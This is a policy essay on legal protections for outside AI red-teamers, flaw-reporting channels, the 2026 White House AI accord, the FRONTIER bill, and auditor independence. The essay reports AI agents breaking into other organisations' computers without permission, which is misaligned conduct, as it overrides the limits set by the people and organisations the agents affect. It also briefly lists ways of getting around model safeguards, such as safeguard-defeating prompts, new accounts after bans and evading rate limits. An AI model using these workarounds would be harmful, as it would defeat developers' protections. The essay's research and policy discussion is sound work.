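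The reason for the refusal helped researchers. Geiger and Chopra explain in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* (Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law) that the office considered three common techniques to fall outside Section 1201: writing prompts that defeat safeguards, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. The student is probably safe from a copyright claim over any of these. But opening a new account after a ban may still breach her contract, and breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but only from Section 1201. The office has begun its tenth review, which will determine which exemptions apply for the next three years.

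No company can waive the last risk, which is criminal liability. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced it.

The evidence on how often this happens is limited. The paper's documented cases against AI researchers are suspensions, while its examples of legal threats come mostly from computer security and social media. The paper also reports that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Its evidence that fear deters research comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead anyway, so it can't show how many were deterred. It does cite some evidence from social media research, a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

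### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under the company's published rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

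The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer log in. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer an open appeals process, and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt it.

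In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law.

The protection a safe harbour gives depends heavily on who decides whether research was in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but each reserved the "sole discretion" to judge good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would therefore have to rely on that same company to judge her fairly. The paper argues that she should be able to justify her conduct in court, and that universities or other independent bodies should help review access and appeals.

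### Where to send a flaw report

Researchers with legal protection still have to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) dealt with how outsiders report flaws in AI systems. Its successor, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 reporting channels and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found that many AI researchers didn't know the developers' channels existed, and that only 3 of the 12 channels allowed anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most asked only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the user reached it through a website, an app or another company's product.

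The same trick can work on several companies' models. The paper found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so a researcher who wants to warn every affected company has to fill in a separate form for each. If she tells only one, the others may stay exposed.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form intended to solve this problem. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which later questions appear, and only six fields are required. If the flaw involves abuse material, the report stops there and the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the researcher can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The form accepts every kind of flaw, a scope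 its designers took partly from the 2025 paper.

Some recipients have committed to connecting their systems to the form. Its designers tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What companies and legislators have adopted

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for firms to reward people who report flaws, published a standard promise for other companies to adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. The promise is voluntary and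 resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal more than the technical half.

CyberScoop contrasted this with the tighter control OpenAI and Anthropic keep over their programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its outside testing network and decides which of them to use. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove it exists. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

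Legislators have done less. The disclose.io review covered ten frontier AI bills in seven states, and four of the bills are already law. Several mention "good faith", but only for developers' statements or employees who report wrongdoing, not for independent testing. The federal FRONTIER bill has no provision for security research either.

The review also warns that the state laws could hinder people who use AI models to test other computer systems. The laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, and the reviewers infer that this gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. No statute orders such refusals, but they already happen. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

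Connecticut's law comes closest to a remedy because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. The reviewers want other states to copy this definition and add a sentence stating that the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. These changes would be easy for legislators to make, but they would protect security professionals more than the student with her chatbot, who has no such permission.

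### Europe's right of access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest thing outside researchers have to a working legal right. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, generally those with at least 45 million users in the EU. It concerns the platforms' data rather than AI models, and it is separate from the yearly audits the act also requires.

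The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that a researcher first has to check whether public data would answer her question. If not, she applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the Digital Services Act. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure and promise to publish her results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

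The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, not the platform itself, decides whether to approve the researcher. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and it must propose an alternative. It can object only that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator rules on the objection.

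Researchers have been able to apply for platform data since October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). By May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests, but none had yet obtained any data, according to a Commission official's remarks reported in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). AI risks were among the most common subjects, according to MLex (2026). In May the Commission and the national regulators met the platforms to help advance the first requests.

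Researchers describe the process as difficult. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected application so that others can learn from it. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the act a landmark but finds that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research. Seven months is early to judge a new procedure, but an AI model can be obsolete in that time, so a similar right for AI research would need much shorter deadlines.

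Enforcement has gone further on public data, which researchers can request from platforms without the full vetting. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three kinds of breach, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. One of its objections was that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data themselves. No US regulator can penalise a company under the state AI laws for using its terms of service against researchers. The EU's AI Act also gives researchers no comparable right against AI developers.

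### Malicious users, dangerous findings and shallow access

Developers worry that criminals could claim protection under a safe harbour by posing as researchers. In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did. Someone who used a model's answer to commit fraud would have broken the rules and the law, and could still be sued or prosecuted.

This answer works well for the legal safe harbour but less well for the technical one. A court can examine a person's conduct months later, but a filter must allow or block a response immediately. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology says that security research and misuse may be hard to tell apart without more context. If a model gives someone useful instructions for growing a pathogen, that person will still have them even if they are later found to have acted in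 bad faith.

The proposal therefore offers developers a choice. They could let universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, and give each institution its own access keys so they could trace misuse to it. Or they could keep their filters and suspensions but add a fair, independent appeal. Advance approval makes more sense for the most dangerous subjects, and appeals for something like the hate speech test. But advance approval favours researchers who belong to an institution. Disclose.io wants developers to publish their criteria for vetting so that independent researchers can qualify too.

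Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. The usual 90 days of secrecy gives a developer time to repair ordinary software, but nobody may know how to repair a weakness shared by many models. Faster reporting to every affected company would help, although a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by keeping no central copy of the reports. Without clear rules, many researchers already post ways around safeguards on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, while others tell only a few friends and the developer never hears.

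The most serious limitation is that volunteers have little access. Thorough testing often requires a fixed version of the model, the version from before safety training, or the probabilities behind each word it produces. Developers rarely offer these to the public, though evaluators under contract sometimes get more. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally, so no safe harbour would have helped the public foresee the Hugging Face break-in.

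Longpre and colleagues present safe harbours as a minimum that deeper, earlier or subsidised access could build on. For now, researchers who want to look inside a model have good reason to choose one with public weights, such as Meta's Llama, because they can run it on their own machines without fear of losing an account. As a result, outside researchers may examine the most closely guarded models least thoroughly.

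## The case for voluntary commitments and standards first

Developers could promise to bring in outside evaluators while specialists work out how to evaluate AI systems well. Legislators could make audits compulsory once they knew what a good audit requires. The Trump administration prefers this approach. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) and promised to work with outside auditors. Part of the industry also wants Congress to replace state audit laws with one national rule.

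### Why wait for standards

A test in a statute can go out of date before legislators amend it, whereas a regulator can rewrite a technical document fairly quickly. China's question-bank test for chatbots, from February 2024, shows how soon a test can become outdated. It made sense when officials worried mainly about what chatbots said. But in the incidents of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and a model could do that even after passing every question in the bank.

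The Business Software Alliance made a similar argument against California's audit laws, according to MLex (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, raised a related problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint reads as a list of duties, including third-party audits and comparable transparency reports, but the institute calls it "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, nobody can compare two developers' reports until the developers measure the same thing in the same way.

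This argument has less force against laws that leave the methods open. The Illinois law doesn't name any test. Under the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, an official would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them at least once a year. But the bill also illustrates the danger, because the official could raise but not lower the compute threshold that determines which developers it covers. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

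Supporters of waiting also worry about wasted effort. California and New York already have different deadlines for reporting incidents. If New York passes its verification bills, a developer will need a yearly report for Illinois and another for New York, with different contents and different rules on who publishes them. The few people qualified to do this work would spend part of their time checking the same company twice.

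So far, though, the state laws conflict very little. New York requires the same frameworks as California, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national compliance standard. Conflicts between state laws could still grow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that more states would probably follow California.

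Speed is the best argument for voluntary agreements. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to have auditors about three months after signing. In Illinois, the audit requirement starts in 2028, nearly three years after the first audit bill in February 2025. But voluntary agreements are only useful if companies keep them, and most leading developers were slow to let the British institute test unreleased models after the Bletchley Park summit.

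### The four commitments

The accord came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta reported incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump signed it, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, did not sign.

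Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
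- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei was more cautious,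 calling the accord only "a start".

On the day the accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team like the one in the accord can raise concerns without changing anything. The accord's remedy is a board committee that would hear from the auditors as well as the company's own staff.

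The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will implement the technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to meet and review compliance.

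On this schedule, the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. If a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later have to judge its own work. The board committee may also meet before any auditor has had time to report.

### What the accord leaves open

Suppose one company gives a team of 20 specialists six months to examine all its controls and publishes their report. Another pays a consultant to spend a week interviewing its security manager about biological threats and keeps the report private. Both could say they had kept their promise.

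Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticised the accord in *Fortune* in November for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties to the developer, published methods and independent reviews of their work. Reports should also state what the assessor did not examine, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

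Schellman sells assessments of this kind and issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, so stricter rules on who may do the work could bring it business. But her main point is correct, as the accord's text shows. The White House timetable, which came four weeks after her article, still did not define a qualified auditor. Defenders of the accord could reply that the companies' regular meetings are meant to settle such questions, but then the developers would be writing the qualifications for their own auditors.

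It is also unclear what the auditor will examine. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", which is narrower than whether the model is safe. A monitoring system can work as its designers intended and still miss an attack they never considered. The December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds like a broader and more continuous job. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded outside evaluators and might argue that these evaluators meet the commitment. The deadline will probably lead to more changes at the other four companies.

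Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. According to MLex, the administration faced criticism for keeping private the details of its other voluntary scheme, an assessment programme promised in a June executive order.

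Breaking the accord carries no set penalty, and Semafor called it "nonbinding" in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning is vague, but existing law might give it some force. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the task force's leaders, can sue companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. If a company wrote the audit promise into its frontier AI framework, Illinois law would also require the company to keep it, and the state's attorney general could sue if it didn't.

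### One national rule or several state rules

The US Constitution lets Congress override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court victory or an act of Congress.

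Representative Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, offered a compromise in June 2026. Their draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years while creating federal duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office said in a document reported by ArcaMax that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER bill followed in July. Its pre-emption clause is narrower but has no end date.

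Under the clause, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The effects would probably differ from one state law to another.

| State law | What it does | Likely effect of the FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
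| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents | The state could no longer enforce these duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires similar disclosures and a yearly audit | The state could no longer enforce the disclosures or the audit |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate evaluators | Probably survives, because developers don't have to use them |
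| California AB 1405 | Requires auditors to register | Probably survives, because its duties fall mainly on auditors |

State whistleblower protections would probably survive as well, because they are outside the three subjects. The bill doesn't define "new", so Illinois could argue that its law is exempt because it predates the bill. The word "enforce" makes that argument difficult, since a state can only enforce a law that already exists.

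The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say that developers need one clear standard instead of a patchwork. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan called the bill a "single, clear national standard to build on". OpenAI's Chris Lehane also prefers federal requirements, partly because Congress could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. Unlike the administration, OpenAI wants assessments to be compulsory, and it supported the California bills while it waited for federal requirements.

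A federal law could also give officials powers that the state laws lack. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. State attorneys general could sue to enforce some of the bill's other duties, though their cases would pause if the federal government sued over the same violations.

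Opponents fear that states would lose more than they gain. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that pre-emption would start immediately, while the market for federal assessments would take years to build.

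If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, but developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish the federal equivalent. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online in the meantime, but no state could penalise them for ignoring the promises in them. The Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028 would not happen, and the federal compliance audits would start two months later. So Carson's complaint applies less to the yearly audit than to the frameworks and the licensed IVOs.

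Congress could fix this fairly easily by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement begins. It could also restore the three-year limit from the June draft. A permanent national rule fits badly with the argument that evaluation methods are too new to legislate. If nobody yet knows the best way to run an audit, Illinois and New York could try different ways and Congress could copy the better one.

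### How buyers and insurers could create demand

Customers can also demand audits that no law requires. Suppose a state tax agency wants a chatbot to answer questions from the public. It could accept bids only from developers that supply an independent audit report, less than a year old, covering the version on offer. A developer could legally refuse, but it would lose the sale. A developer that wanted the contract would pay for the audit and could then show the report to other customers.

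In computer security, many business customers similarly ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over data, although no general law requires one. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and a buyer could specify one in a contract. They suggested starting with government purchases, and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also includes a "procurement gate", a condition for selling to the government. The FRONTIER bill would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases, so Illinois could still ask for audits as a customer after losing the power to require them by law.

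But buyers mostly ask about their own risks. The tax agency would want to know whether the chatbot protects taxpayers' records. It would have much less reason to pay to have a model examined that the developer uses only internally.

Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories for this reason. An insurer could refuse to cover a company's AI agents without an audit, or charge less after a good one. AIUC, which insures AI agents, has a certificate called AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC now offers the certificate together with SOC 2 examinations through a partnership with the accountants' body AICPA. The arrangement includes technical tests of agents every three months, compared with the yearly audit in Illinois.

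Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses, such as an agent that gives customers the wrong refunds. Catastrophes are harder to insure because insurers have no past claims to base a price on. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the average yearly loss is $100 million, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the average falls to $10 million. An insurer with no claims data can't easily tell which figure is right, but a good audit could narrow the range.

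The developer may not want the full cover at any price. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its average yearly loss is only $20 million, even at the higher risk. The public would bear the other $80 billion of damage, and neither the developer nor its insurer would have a financial reason to pay for an audit of that part of the risk.

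## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

When a law requires a developer to hire an auditor, the developer usually picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire it again. Companies in most other industries buy their audits the same way. Besides the risk of bribery, an honest auditor may write too favorable a report because it wants to keep the client. A remedy that economists tested on pollution auditors in India greatly reduced false reports. The Illinois audit law and the main US proposals let the developer choose the auditor and have the developer pay it.

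### How a fee can bend an honest report

Auditors in Illinois will have to report a developer's "material deviations" from its duties, a term that leaves room for judgement. If a company promised two weeks of security testing before each release and once did only nine days, an auditor could reasonably call the deviation material or immaterial. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may lean slightly towards "immaterial", perhaps without realising it.

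An auditor can lose a lot of money by issuing an adverse report. Suppose a client brings the auditor $200,000 in profit a year and has a 90% chance of renewing each year. The auditor can expect 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 more years of work. If an adverse report cuts the yearly chance of renewal to 50%, the auditor can expect only 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 more year. The report reduces its expected profit by 8 × $200,000 = $1.6 million.

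A penalty for false reports has to outweigh that loss, so it must exceed $16 million if officials catch one false report in ten. Illinois sets no penalty for careless auditors. Under a licensing scheme, an auditor could lose its licence. Each client in this example is worth $1.8 million in expected profit, so the auditor would need at least nine of them to lose more than $16 million. Few AI auditors will have nine clients of that size.

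These figures are invented, and they leave out the business that a reputation for honesty might bring. They also assume that the client holds a bad report against the auditor permanently. If it did so only at the next renewal, the loss would be $800,000 and the necessary penalty $8 million. Even so, it is hard to deter false reports with penalties alone when officials catch few of them. Under random assignment, a lottery decides who audits the company next year, so the auditor loses no renewals by filing an adverse report.

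### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. This happened even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

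Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which made four changes over two years:

- a lottery assigned an auditor to each plant;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
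- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that to about 5%.

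Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from firms responding to different incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants responded by cutting pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because accurate reports rarely led to punishment unless pollution was far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more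 than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor without input from the regulator or the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. A company can evidently keep paying for its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

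### What carries over to AI

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much the lottery achieved by itself. Two findings suggest that the other changes mattered too. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when pay for accuracy began, and an audit firm that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when engineers repeat some readings. If the fee doesn't cover the work, an auditor assigned by lottery still won't do it. And without repeat checks, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work. A legislature that copied only the lottery would adopt a policy that the experiment didn't test.

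The repeat checks would be harder to use for AI audits. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a large gap suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. Officials could check some AI audit findings in the same way, such as whether a developer ran a promised test on a particular date. But two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so officials could rarely base an auditor's pay on such judgements fairly.

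AI also has far fewer auditors and companies to audit than Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Suppose an AI regulator has three qualified evaluators for six developers. If one has recently advised the developer and another has no expertise in biological weapons, only one is left, so the assignment is no longer random. That evaluator still can't lose future audits by writing an adverse report, as long as the regulator ignores the report when making later assignments. But the developer may have other ways to reward the evaluator, such as giving it early access to a new model for its research.

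Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to learn a complicated business. Longer assignments would suit AI, because an evaluator might need months to understand a developer's systems. A three-year assignment that neither side could cancel would give the evaluator time to use what it had learned and still protect it from dismissal.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size for AI evaluation, because many Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. The lesson about punishment probably still applies. The Illinois fines are small for a very rich developer, so even an accurate report might not change its behaviour.

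### Evidence from other industries

Clothing and electronics brands often send inspectors to their suppliers' factories, with either the brand or the factory paying for the visit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when the same individual had inspected the factory before, which is an argument for rotating individual auditors as well as audit firms. The study was observational, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

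Credit rating offers a closer comparison because one agency changed whom it charged. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings, while Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings had been lower, but they rose to match Moody's after it began charging issuers. The increase was concentrated among bonds that posed the greatest conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

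Two other studies of ratings, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, are consistent with this. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, surveillance staff judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the commercial side. That suggests separating the people who win contracts from the people who write the findings, which an AI audit firm could do without any new law.

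The evidence from financial auditing is more favourable to client payment. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from a client and their willingness to warn that the client might fail. The paper suggested that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation kept auditors honest. AI evaluators may have less to fear from lawsuits, since the FRONTIER bill would protect licensed ones from nearly all claims over catastrophes.

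The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), still let companies pay their auditors. But it moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, than auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out.

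Inspection therefore seems to improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor. This weakens the case for a new payment system, but not for re-checking auditors' work. Reputation helps too. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that the more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices even under the old system. In theory, reputation should matter more in a market with few firms, like AI auditing, but they note that reporting has not stayed reliable without public oversight even in very concentrated markets in the United States.

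### What the laws and bills prohibit

Illinois bans the most obvious conflicts of interest. According to Morrison Foerster, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has almost the same rules for its yearly compliance audit, and California's SB 813 includes a similar rule on fees.

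| Law or bill | Who chooses the evaluator | Rule on financial ties | Rule on fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Payment may not depend on the result |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | The developer, if it wants an IVO | The state must consider how an IVO manages conflicts and whether the client controls it | "Reasonable market rates", which may not depend on the result |
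| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Neither payment nor its amount may depend on the result |
| FRONTIER bill, licensed IVO | The developer, from those with a licence | An official would write the rules within 180 days | The same official would require IVOs to report their sources of funding |

A ban on fees tied to results stops a developer from offering $50,000 extra for a clean report. It does not prevent the loss of the $1.6 million in the earlier example, which comes from ordinary decisions not to renew. Brundage and colleagues make the same objection to relying on such a ban. A developer that dislikes its first Illinois report can hire another auditor the following year.

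The bans on financial interests clearly cover an audit firm that owns shares in its client. But the laws expressly allow a normal fee, as Latham & Watkins notes of Illinois, so a firm that earned 80% of its income from one developer could still qualify. Rules in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees as the point at which one client threatens its independence. Brundage and colleagues are unsure that those figures would work in frontier AI, which has few clients. A small specialist with four equal clients would earn 25% of its fees from each. A higher limit, or a duty to publish the percentage, would be more realistic.

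Neither the Illinois act nor SB 813 sets such a limit, but California's agency could include one in its criteria. The final text of SB 813 in GovBuddy requires those criteria to address whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgement. IVOs must also report to the agency and the legislature each year any funding changes that bear on their independence. The official in charge of the FRONTIER scheme could go further, since that bill calls for rules on IVOs' revenue and checks on their staff and leaders.

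Individual auditors' shares are a harder problem. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no direct stake in the developer and that other team members disclose theirs. The Illinois and FRONTIER bans apply to the "third party", so it is unclear whether they cover its employees' shares. Either way, the audit report must disclose the team's conflicts of interest.

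Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its standard, AEF-1, payment should not depend on results, and evaluators must disclose financial dependence on a developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He gives a hypothetical example of an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the developer during an assessment. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is plausible because developers are the field's best-paying employers, and requiring evaluators to report job offers would add almost no burden.

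### What the alternatives would cost

No single change removes every source of pressure on an evaluator.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool funded by a levy | The developer can delay payment or bargain the fee down | The developer can still choose a lenient evaluator | The levy, and staff to set fair fees |
| Assignment by a regulator or lottery | The developer can shop for a lenient evaluator | The developer can still offer jobs or early access | Poor matches when few evaluators qualify |
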